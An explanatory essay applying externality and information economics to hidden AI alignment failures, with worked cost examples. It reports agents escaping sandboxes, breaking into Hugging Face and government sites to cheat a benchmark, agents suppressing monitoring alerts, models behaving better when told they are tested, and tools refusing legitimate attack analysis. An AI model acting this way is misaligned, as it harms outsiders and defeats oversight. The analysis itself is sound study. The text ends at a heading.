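# How the costs of hard-to-detect AI safety failures are shared between developers and the public

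## Private and public costs of a hidden failure

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm, the company that trained it rarely bears the whole loss. Some of it may fall on the business using the system, on that business's customers, and on people who had no dealings with either company. This division matters before any harm occurs, because a company deciding how much to spend on safety has a much stronger financial reason to count the losses it expects to bear itself than to count the rest. Economists have studied the same problem with factory smoke for a century. AI complicates it because some faults stay hidden through testing, sale and ordinary use, so buyers, courts and regulators may learn of them only after the damage, or never.

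### Alignment and hidden failures

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what people intend it to pursue. It is hard to achieve because engineers train a modern system on large amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and the mathematical target they train it towards captures only part of what they want. For example, a model may be trained to predict the next word in a text when its makers want a product that is accurate and helpful (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, second edition, 2026).

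Real alignment means an AI system pursues what its developer and users intend even when nobody is checking. A hidden failure is a fault in a system's aims or behaviour that ordinary testing and use do not reveal before it does harm.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that illustrates a hidden failure. Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. A tester who announced the test would have recorded the 7% rate for Fable 5.2, while customers would have experienced the 34% rate. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

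A fault can also stay hidden even when the model shows no sign of recognising a test. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models.

Test scores can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the evaluation was for changed the results considerably, but telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. That may reconcile their finding with peralice's, since the line peralice added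 also named what the benchmark measured. Either way, a good score is weak evidence that a system is sound. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's use of monitoring and adversarial audits alongside fixed tests, and acknowledges that each method has limitations.

### Private cost and external cost

A firm's private cost is what the firm itself pays to make and sell its product: wages, electricity, computing power, rent. An external cost is harm from the activity that falls on people other than those who profit from it or pay for it. By the definition in the San Francisco Fed's *What is the difference between private and social costs* (2002), such costs come directly from producing or delivering a good, yet the producer does not pay them directly. The IPCC, the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change, writes the relation as a sum:

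Social cost = external cost + private cost

Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, uses the standard example of pollution. A polluting firm weighs its own costs against its own profits, but ignores the harm to nearby homeowners, the extra medical bills and the lost tourism. Because the firm's costs are lower than the total cost to society, it produces too much. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters according to how much they harm others, so that firms would have to pay for that harm.

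### Who can end up paying

The developer is the company that trains the AI model. After a failure, the developer may owe damages or fines and may have to repair the model.

The deployer, the company or person that puts a model to use, is often more directly exposed to its failures than the developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that install a chatbot built on another company's model. The chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. The paper's mathematical model assumes that only the agencies bear such losses, because outsiders find it difficult to hold the developer responsible for what its buyers do with an AI model. The developer may then spend too little on safety, since its fees do not capture the full value of a safer product. The analysis covers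 only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how a company that harms its customers can lose revenue, damage its reputation, or face fines or lawsuits. When these losses add up to less than the harm, the company has reason to spend too little on preventing it.

A third party is a person or organization harmed by an AI system that is not its developer, deployer or customer, such as a hospital that loses its records because another company's AI agent broke into its network. Third parties can't respond by taking their business elsewhere, as a customer could, but they can sue if they know who caused the harm.

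Insurers and taxpayers later take on losses that first fell on others. The hospital's insurer may cover part of the damage and recover the money by raising premiums the next year, including for policyholders who have never used an AI system. If the insurance runs out, or the harm is so large that a government feels obliged to step in, taxpayers pay for emergency services and relief.

### Why smoke is easier to price

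Pigou's approach suits smoke because an inspector can put a meter on a chimney, the chimney has an owner, and researchers can estimate how much a tonne of soot harms people downwind. A government can then charge by the tonne without waiting for anyone to fall ill or working out whose soot was responsible. Greenhouse gases are harder to deal with because their harm spreads worldwide and builds up over decades. Helbling called them the most pressing and complex externality problem of the day. But a government can still roughly estimate a power station's emissions from the amount of coal it burned.

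Hidden failures have no standard unit of measurement, as emissions have the tonne. From outside, a system with a hidden fault looks much like one without it until the fault causes harm. The harm may also be hard to recognise when it occurs. Bad code that a model writes this year may let an intruder into a system three years later. Poor financial advice may cost a million people $50 each, which is too little for any of them to hire a lawyer. A failure inside a company may be mistaken for an employee's error.

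Private bargaining, the other classic answer, works no better. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that polluters and their neighbours could sometimes settle the matter by contract, with one side paying the other to cut the pollution or put up with it. Helbling points out that such contracts need clear rights, cheap negotiation and no important gap in what the two sides know. They fail when nobody can tell who is responsible for the damage, or when the neighbours cannot verify that the polluter took the precautions it promised. A hidden failure raises both difficulties, and the people it will eventually harm do not yet know that it will harm them.

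Bengio and colleagues treat AI harms in general as a market failure on much the same grounds. Firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many AI harms fall on third parties. In their example, people use a system to make intimate images of someone without consent, and the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not counted in the cost of developing the product. Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Legal liability is also uncertain. Responsibility is spread among model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and full information about how developers manage risk is not public, so a victim may struggle to connect the harm to a particular design choice.

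These claims rest more on economic theory than on measurement. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared AI harms with pollution and tobacco, but acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. The theory predicts the direction of the incentive but not how far safety spending falls short.

### Aligned with whom

Real alignment is defined by the intentions of developers and users, which may be bad for everybody else. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, therefore distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has direct alignment if its goals fit those of its operator, regardless of its effects on other people, and social alignment if its goals fit those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The "operator" is whoever creates, runs and controls the system, which includes both the developer and the deployer.

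They illustrate the difference with two programmers. Ted builds software to screen job applications and removes race from the training data to prevent racial bias. The software infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its choices are still biased. Ted did not get what he wanted, so this is a failure of direct alignment. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, finds that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system does what Mark wanted but harms society. In a variant, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, so the same software causing the same harm counts as a failure of direct alignment.

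Social alignment is the harder standard to define, because people disagree about what society should want and no general method short of dictatorship can combine their preferences into one complete and consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit settle for choices nearly everyone agrees on, such as saving lives. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, prefers to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that, since a company's shareholders and the people its system affects may answer differently.

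A hidden failure usually starts out like Ted's, as a fault the developer does not want. But it may stay in place for a reason closer to Mark's, which is that removing it would cost the developer more than it stands to lose from the fault. The company then has no financial reason to pay for a fix, even if its engineers have one ready.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer sells a system with a hidden failure. All the figures here are yearly and invented for illustration. The system has a 1% chance of doing $50bn of harm to third parties. The expected harm, meaning the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, is

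1% × $50bn = $500m

In most years nobody loses anything, and in a very bad year the loss is a hundred times the $500m average. That average is still the right figure to compare with the cost of prevention, at least for a society that can spread the risk.

A true fix, which removes the fault itself, costs $200m, while a cosmetic fix, which removes only the visible signs, may cost much less. The true fix would save society as a whole an expected $500m, for an expected net gain of $300m. If it cost $600m, society would do better to accept the risk. Korinek and Balwit argue more generally that social alignment requires weighing external costs properly, which seldom means reducing them to zero.

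The developer does a different sum. The tracing chance, the probability that someone proves the harm came from this developer's system, is 25%. Proof is a stiffer requirement than suspicion: LaCroix notes that people can observe an outcome and still be unable to verify it before a court. And the developer can pay at most $10bn, whatever a court awards. Assume that it is liable whenever the harm is traced, and leave aside lost sales and reputation. Its expected payment is

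1% × 25% × $10bn = $25m

So the developer would spend $200m to save itself an expected $25m, and a firm that cared only about profit would leave the fault in place. Victims, their insurers and taxpayers would bear the remaining $475m of expected harm. If the failure happened, they would bear the full $50bn if nobody traced it and $40bn if somebody did.

Two separate gaps produce this result, one in tracing and one in the ability to pay. Closing either of them alone is not enough:

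| Tracing chance | Most the developer can pay | Developer's expected payment | Is the $200m fix worth buying for the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $10bn | $25m | No |
| 100% | $10bn | $100m | No |
| 25% | $50bn | $125m | No |
| 100% | $50bn | $500m | Yes |

If every failure were traced to the developer, its expected liability would be four times as large but still only half the cost of the fix. If the developer instead had much more money to pay damages, its expected liability would be five times as large, which is still less than the cost of the fix.

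The limit on payment matters more as the possible harm grows. If the system could do $500bn of damage instead of $50bn, the expected public harm would rise tenfold to $5bn, but the developer's expected payment would still be $25m. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when the harm exceeds its assets and insurance. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a survey of 272 specialists, one anonymous expert commented that a developer whose AI caused human extinction would never be held liable for the deaths. That is one person's view and not a finding of the survey, but the arithmetic supports it.

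The fix saves the developer money only if the chance of the failure being traced, multiplied by the amount the developer would actually pay, exceeds $20bn. If that chance is 25%, the payment would have to exceed $80bn, which is more than the harm itself. Damages multipliers, which increase awards to make up for untraced cases, could in principle raise the bill that high, but this developer would still have only $10bn to pay it.

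## Which losses come back to the developer

The worked example left out lost sales and damage to reputation. A developer that expects to pay only $25m in damages might still buy the $200m fix if the failure would also drive away customers, delay its next model or frighten investors. That depends largely on whom the failure hurts. Some people concerned with AI safety expect it to mostly hurt the companies that use the faulty system, while others expect it to mostly hurt everyone else.

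### A bad employee or a polluter

The hopeful argument is that a misaligned AI system acts inside the business of the company using it, so the company is more like a firm with a dishonest employee, careless accounts or engineers who secretly cut corners than like a polluter. Firms spend a good deal to prevent such problems, even when prevention is expensive in the short term.

The argument also assumes that AI abilities will improve gradually. If they do, companies will lose money on many failures that are worse than a laboratory demonstration but far short of a catastrophe before anything catastrophic happens. For instance, a system might invent sales figures or leave a security hole in a company's software. After such losses, companies will insist on systems they can trust, and developers will have to supply them. People who take this view concede that it fails if nearly all the damage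 falls on outsiders, and they are unsure how much will.

On the opposing view, early failures will still hurt the companies using AI. Suppose some systems start falsifying accounts, and the developer penalises this in training until the false accounts stop appearing. The training may have removed the tendency or taught the system to hide it, but the customer's books look the same either way. Since the customer has stopped losing money, it has little reason to pay for a deeper investigation. Regulators see the same improvement and may require every developer to use that method. When a failure still gets through, people blame the ordinary imperfections of a method that mostly works. Meanwhile, companies give the systems more and more control, until a fault that nobody removed can do catastrophic damage.

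Antibiotic overuse is similar. A prescription may help the patient who takes it, but the bacterial resistance it promotes harms other people later, so the result can be bad even when everyone acts sensibly.

Pessimists also point to climate change, where major polluters have disputed the problem or advertised token measures despite decades of measurements. Pessimists expect AI to be even harder. Much of the technology for cutting emissions already exists, but nobody has a proven method of producing real alignment, and outsiders would struggle to tell useful safety measures from useless ones. The profits at stake may also be larger, and the most alarming failures may come when little time is left to respond.

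Knowing how much of the damage falls on the company using the system, and whether hiding a fault costs less than removing it, would do much to settle the dispute. The antibiotic comparison depends mainly on the cost of hiding faults. A company could bear the whole cost of the failures it sees, pay only to stop those failures, and still leave the public with a larger cost.

### Customers and strangers

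Whether losses come back to the developer can depend on whom the accident harms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes product accidents, in which a company's product harms the people who buy or use it, from non-product accidents, in which the company's activities harm strangers. Trout argues that market forces add to the pressure of legal liability when the accident involves a product or the risk is small, since customers who have had a bad experience can stop buying. Markets put much less pressure on a company whose accidents are catastrophic and harm people who were never its customers.

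Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends that governments make developers buy insurance, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. He says the company did not fund the research. His general list of incentives draws mainly on economic theory, but its predictions can be tested against actual cases. If the theory is right, developers will take more care over the products they sell than over internal experiments that endanger outsiders. After an accident that doesn't involve a product, sales will hold up, and the victims will receive little compensation unless a court or government intervenes.

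Trout also lists conditions that weaken market discipline even for product accidents. Buyers often know less than the seller about a product's dangers, which is almost always true of a hidden failure. Companies in the same industry can also share a reputation. An AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island, the 1979 partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant, would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the developer responsible would share the loss with its competitors.

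Adding lost profit to the worked example shows how much the identity of the victims matters. Suppose the failure hurts customers instead of strangers. They know whose system they were using, so the developer loses their business even if nobody can prove the case in court. The fix then pays for itself if the failure would cost the developer $17.5bn in lost profit:

1% × $17.5bn + $25m = $200m

If the failure hurts strangers, customers hear whose system was responsible only when somebody traces it, which happens 25% of the time. The lost profit would then have to reach $70bn:

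1% × 25% × ($70bn + $10bn) = $200m

The second calculation probably overstates how much of the loss comes back to the developer. It assumes that customers will leave over harm to other people, and that a developer with $70bn less profit can still pay $10bn in damages.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents got out of their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and reached the internet. They then tried to get material from Hugging Face that would help them cheat on the test.

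Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and found that the agents had been active inside its systems for roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The direct damage to customers was small for an intrusion, because the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to cybersecurity benchmarks.

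This is a very clear case of a non-product accident. OpenAI was running an experiment on its own behalf, one of the models involved was not on sale, and the victim had not agreed to take part. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) explains that some security researchers blame human error, because OpenAI may not have isolated the test environment properly. But a badly built sandbox only gave the agents an opportunity. Taking it was a fault in their behaviour, which a better sandbox would contain but not remove.

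Hugging Face bore the first losses, because its staff had to detect the break-in, stop it and work out what had happened. Commercial AI tools refused to help analyse the attack because they couldn't distinguish an investigator handling malicious code from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM 5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines to go through the record. Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’* reports, citing Reuters, that OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until Hugging Face had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI. The two companies began discussing the attack on or around 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

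Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then asked OpenAI to publish the agents' full traces, the step-by-step records of what they did, so that researchers would not have to rely on a company's summary. He also asked for $100m worth of computing power, rather than cash, for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July.

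Delangue later told CNN that the two sides were having "good talks" about the computing power. He said he would not sue because Hugging Face, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the desire for a long court fight with the largest AI developers, and because he thought cooperation mattered more, according to the Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He still wanted the law to hold companies responsible for such mistakes.

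OpenAI met part of the request for openness in August, when it published a technical account of the breach. It also commissioned an independent report. What happened with the $100m is less clear. Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried to invest $100m in Hugging Face after the attack and that the talks failed. The investment would not have been compensation anyway, because OpenAI would have received a stake in return. In September the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn. The breach evidently did not ruin the company, though we can't tell from the price what it would have sold for otherwise.

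Hugging Face chose not to claim damages, even though OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. OpenAI could easily have paid $100m, as it was seeking at least $30bn from investors. The worked example assumes that the developer pays whenever somebody traces the harm. If only half of traced victims claimed, the developer's expected payment in the example would fall from $25m to $12.5m.

### Who went to court

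Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided it was important that "somebody do it" after Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue and Nvidia announced the purchase, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

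LASST accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", which is close to the economist's definition of an external cost. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, connects the phrase with a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. If every organisation must spend more on security because developers' agents may break in, part of the cost of precaution has moved from the developers to everyone else, even in years when no agent breaks in.

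LASST claims only a modest loss of its own, saying it had to divert staff and money to explaining the breach to regulators and the public. A sceptic could reply that LASST, as an advocacy group, chose to do this work, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST is not seeking damages, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. It wants an order that would stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. A win could raise OpenAI's future spending on safety, but it would not repay anyone for July's losses.

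Governments have more leverage than a company of 200 people. Fifteen states joined a coalition demanding answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and their taxpayers are paying for this work. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports Attorney General Rob Bonta's claim that OpenAI withheld details of the incidents after telling his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says that it has been transparent and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

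California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant in its suit against OpenAI. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 for the two OpenAI entities named. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. The state is also asking for an order making OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more. No court had ruled on the state's claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described them.

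California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases to the public but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. This allegation bears directly on Trout's division, because a developer that cared more about customers than strangers would behave this way. The practice may also have an innocent explanation, since testers need to see what a model can do without safeguards to judge how dangerous it is. That would justify removing the model's restrictions, but it would also call for a stronger sandbox and closer supervision.

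### Government websites and Anthropic's tests

Hugging Face was not the only outsider affected. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. According to Dagens PS's *AI-agenterna gick bananas*, an agent got into the systems of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by the government agency Services Australia. An Australian Senate inquiry then called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a hearing. Australian taxpayers fund both the agency's security work and the inquiry, and most of them had no say in whether OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI faced political pressure that Hugging Face could not have applied alone. The division between customers and strangers therefore needs refining, because a stranger with the power to summon executives or pass laws can get a developer's attention without buying anything from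 it.

After OpenAI acknowledged the July breach, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* mentions disclosures by Anthropic and Google. These too were non-product accidents, and any work needed to investigate and repair the affected systems fell first to the organisations that owned them.

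Neither side of the original argument considered that market discipline weakens as the problem spreads. A customer who dislikes what OpenAI's agents did can punish the company only by moving to a safer supplier. If the leading suppliers have all had similar incidents, the customer has no obvious alternative. OpenAI's defence that every major laboratory has the same problem may be fair, but it also implies that no single developer stands to lose many sales over it.

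### What the incidents cost OpenAI

OpenAI nevertheless suffered substantial losses, some of them the kind a bad employee would cause an employer. California alleges that agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were therefore also a danger to OpenAI, and whatever it does to protect itself may protect others too. OpenAI hired outside advisers, restricted its agents' internet access and increased monitoring.

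The larger losses came from delays. In September, after cases involving US government websites became public, OpenAI announced a pause in training its latest models. Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face* reports that later that month the company held back the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns. Weeks without training and a missing product set back a company competing to have the best model, though OpenAI's rivals may gain some of the business it gives up.

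OpenAI's pause in training is hard to explain by fear of unhappy customers, since nobody outside the company was using the models in training. It suggests that publicity, government pressure or the company's own concern about its systems can make it spend money on protecting strangers. OpenAI's motive for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear, because customers would have used the model inside their own businesses, where a fault could have hurt them and cost OpenAI future sales. An unnamed Silicon Valley lawyer quoted by Dagens PS thinks the serious legal risk begins when a developer releases agents to users who then lose control of them or use them to commit crimes.

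OpenAI also delayed selling shares to the public. On 12 September, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reported that Altman linked the delay to concerns about AI safety. Two days later, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported his assurance that the company would not rush. According to Yeniçağ's *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*, he later worried that investors' short-term expectations could clash with slowing down for safety, which amounts to an admission that safety can be bad for near-term profits. He also said OpenAI would not stop developing its most advanced models.

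Safety may not be the only reason OpenAI delayed its IPO. Anthropic and Oura also postponed theirs, and Oura makes smart rings, so rogue AI agents don't explain its delay. In *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Oura Have Delayed Their IPOs*, Taube quotes a finance professor who blames volatile markets and high interest rates. A company that would have waited anyway loses nothing extra by citing safety.

OpenAI's customers and investors stayed. Dagens PS reports that so many people wanted GPT-6 Astra, the model then on sale, that OpenAI had to suspend new purchases of its most expensive ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI was seeking $30bn at a valuation of about $1.4tn. The $100m of computing power that Delangue requested is less than 0.01% of that valuation. This evidence fits Trout's prediction that harm to strangers does little to drive customers away, although nobody can know whether sales would have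 grown faster without the incidents.

The 2026 cases support only part of the pessimistic argument. The victims received little and demand held up, but the developer lost time and money, mostly through its own decisions and pressure from governments. Those losses can deter carelessness even though none of the money reaches the people harmed. However, they came after the break-ins, and the resulting protection was incomplete. California says an agent escaped again on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. By the state's account, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

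### When the customer is the victim

If Trout is right, OpenAI should feel more market pressure when its products hurt its users. At least eight states were suing the company over its chatbot before California filed its case about the break-ins. They allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model.

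The protections show that OpenAI spends money on user safety, but not whether lost sales prompted the spending, because the company also faced lawsuits and public criticism. Demand for its newest model gives little sign that customers are leaving in large numbers. One reason may be that the people harmed are a small share of users, while the rest find the product useful and never encounter the fault. Someone who takes bad medical advice may also never learn that the advice made them ill. Market discipline depends on customers noticing failures, so a hidden failure can escape it even when the victim pays for the product.

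A customer's use of the product can also harm strangers. The states also allege that ChatGPT coached users to hurt or kill other people. In such a case the victim is not the customer, so the company could keep every subscription while the victim's family bears the loss.

### The failures nobody recorded

The incidents described here are all ones that someone detected, because undetected failures cannot appear in lawsuits or news reports. The known cases are therefore a poor sample of all failures. This selection problem affects any attempt to settle the original dispute by looking at who has borne the losses so far.

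Hugging Face was unusually well placed to catch an AI intruder. It is an AI company, it detected the attack with its own AI system, and its staff knew how to run an open model when commercial tools refused to help. Even so, it announced only that an autonomous agent system had broken in, and the public learned that the agents were OpenAI's when OpenAI came forward a few days later. A small hospital or local council might have missed the intrusion or blamed an ordinary criminal.

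Several earlier incidents also surfaced late. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a repository of shared software, in May and reached the Australian websites in June, but both incidents became public only after the July breach. According to Dagens PS, Reuters has reported that agents had been probing Hugging Face for weaknesses months before they got in. If the July attack had failed, or if Hugging Face had not noticed it, OpenAI and its competitors might not have reviewed their records.

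Incident counts differ widely. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control when the state sued, but had allegedly admitted more than 80 to investigators. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents. These figures cover different things, so they can't be added together. The more than 80 are losses of control reported by the company, not confirmed break-ins, and many of the possible examples may turn out to be trivial.

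More monitoring will help, but monitors can also miss incidents. Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A developer that relied on those alerts would have found fewer incidents, because the behaviour it was looking for included suppressing the alerts.

Studying only the failures that somebody traces can make the developer's share of the harm look too large. If four failures like the one in the worked example each do $50bn of harm, and each has a 25% chance of being traced, then on average one is traced and the developer pays $10bn. That is 20% of the harm from the traced failure, but only 5% of the $200bn of harm from all four.

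The real distortion could be smaller, because severe failures are probably easier to notice than mild ones, so the undetected cases may do less harm on average. It could also be larger, because slow-acting faults such as insecure code could be both serious and hard to trace, especially once the developer has replaced the model. The delays and lawsuits of 2026 all followed incidents that had been detected and attributed to a developer. Failures that stay hidden lead to neither, so a developer that searches its records more thoroughly than its rivals may face more delays and lawsuits.

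## When looking safe costs less than being safe

A developer that searches its records thoroughly for failures can look more dangerous than a rival that doesn't, even though its systems may be no worse and it knows more about what needs repair. Customers, investors and regulators have little besides the published results to judge by.

Apparent safety means good results on the tests, metrics and incidents that outsiders can see. Real alignment has to hold even when nobody checks. If a system handles a million tasks in a year and outsiders see a thousand of them, its apparent safety depends only on that thousand, while its alignment depends on all million and on why it behaves well. A system that behaves well only while someone is watching isn't aligned, even if someone watches all year.

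Apparent safety and real alignment can each occur without the other. Fable 5.2 took fewer illegitimate shortcuts once peralice told it about the benchmark, while the models that Hsu and Arnesen compared behaved worse in tests than in similar real use. Real alignment tends to bring apparent safety with it, because removing a fault usually improves the visible results too. But a developer paid only for the visible results has reason to look for a cheaper way to produce them.

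### Quality that buyers cannot check

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer and all of them ought to change hands. At a price p, however, owners offer only the cars worth p or less to them. The average quality on sale is then p/2, and a buyer values the average car at

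3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4

The average car on offer is worth less to buyers than the asking price, so nobody buys. Cutting the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them and the average quality falls again.

The market for AI has not collapsed in this way. Customers can see most of what they pay for, such as whether the code runs and whether the summary is any good. But they can't see whether a product is free of hidden failures, so the market fails only for that feature. Akerlof's more general point applies to it directly. When buyers judge by an average, most of the reward for good quality goes to sellers as a group, and very little goes to the seller who provided it.

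Suppose ten developers sell similar systems, and each one's customers would pay it $300m more a year if they knew its system was sound. A true fix costs $200m, so it would be worth buying if customers could tell which systems had it. But if one developer buys the fix and customers can't tell which, they know only that one system in ten is sound, and they will pay each developer a tenth of the premium, or $30m. The developer that spent $200m gets $30m back, and its nine rivals get $30m each without spending anything. If all ten bought the fix, each would collect the full $300m, but any one of them could then drop it and save $200m while losing only $30m in revenue.

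Guarantees and brand names sustain the used-car trade because buyers learn within a few months of driving whether a car was a lemon, and can then claim on the guarantee or warn other people. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described what they called credence goods, whose quality a buyer can't judge cheaply even after using them. For example, if a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the driver never finds out whether the old part needed replacing.

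Freedom from hidden failures is a credence quality. At the worked example's 1% annual chance of disaster, a faulty system has about a 90% chance of running for ten years without one (0.99^10), compared with 100% for a sound system. A customer who has used the product for a decade without a disaster has therefore learned almost nothing about which system they bought.

An AI developer may not know whether its own system has a hidden failure, or whether its engineers' latest repair fixed the problem or only appeared to. Both theories leave this out, since Akerlof's sellers know which cars are lemons and the mechanic knows whether the part was worn. Fraud is therefore a poor description of much of what happens with AI. The case for spending more is also weaker, because the developer can't confirm that it got what it paid extra for unless it also pays for expensive human checking.

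### Strong rewards for the measured task

Even a developer that wants real alignment has to divide its engineers' time between visible and invisible work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay people who divide their time this way. They began with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drop creative thinking and good writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the opponents could be right, and that a fixed wage with no bonus can be the best contract even if the test is objective and teachers respond strongly to money. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her classes the answers to the state tests. This was a cosmetic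 fix that raised the students' scores without improving their skills.

A small version of their model shows the mechanism. Let a developer put effort *a* into apparent safety and effort *r* into the part of real alignment that doesn't show. Each unit of *a* earns it *p* and each unit of *r* earns it *q*. The effort costs

½a² + ½r² + k·a·r

where *k* describes how the two kinds of work interact. If *k* is positive, more work on one makes the other costlier, as happens when both need the same few engineers. If *k* is negative, work on one makes the other cheaper. The developer adds effort to each until the last unit costs as much as it earns:

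a + k·r = p

r + k·a = q

Solving the pair for real alignment gives

r = (q − k·p) / (1 − k²)

In the formula, the developer's effort on real alignment falls as the reward for apparent safety, *p*, rises. With *k* = 0.5 and *q* = 6, the developer puts 1.33 units of effort into real alignment when *p* is 10 and none when *p* is 12. This drop happens because customers or regulators care more about test results, even though the reward for real alignment hasn't changed.

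The conclusion reverses if *k* is negative. With *k* = −0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, raising *p* from 10 to 12 increases the effort on real alignment from 14.7 to 16, because the visible work now makes the hidden work easier. So we can't tell from the theory alone whether pressing developers for better test scores does harm. That depends on whether the methods that improve scores also help remove faults, which is an engineering question. This version leaves out measurement errors and the worker's dislike of an uncertain income, both of which are in the full model.

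A school board that fears the distortion can lower the bonus. No one can do this for an AI developer, because customers, journalists and investors all respond separately to visible results and can't agree to respond less. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer could pay one team by its test results and give another team fixed salaries to look for hidden faults. That would keep the second team's attention on hidden faults, but the same weak reward *q* would still govern how many people the company hired for it.

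*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies the result to AI systems themselves. When engineers train a system by reward, the reward works like an employment contract and, like most contracts, omits things that its writers didn't foresee or couldn't measure. Training hard on the measurable part may make the system worse at the unmeasurable part. The distortion can therefore occur twice, once when outsiders reward the developer for what they can see and again when the developer trains the model on what its engineers can score.

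### The cosmetic fix in the worked example

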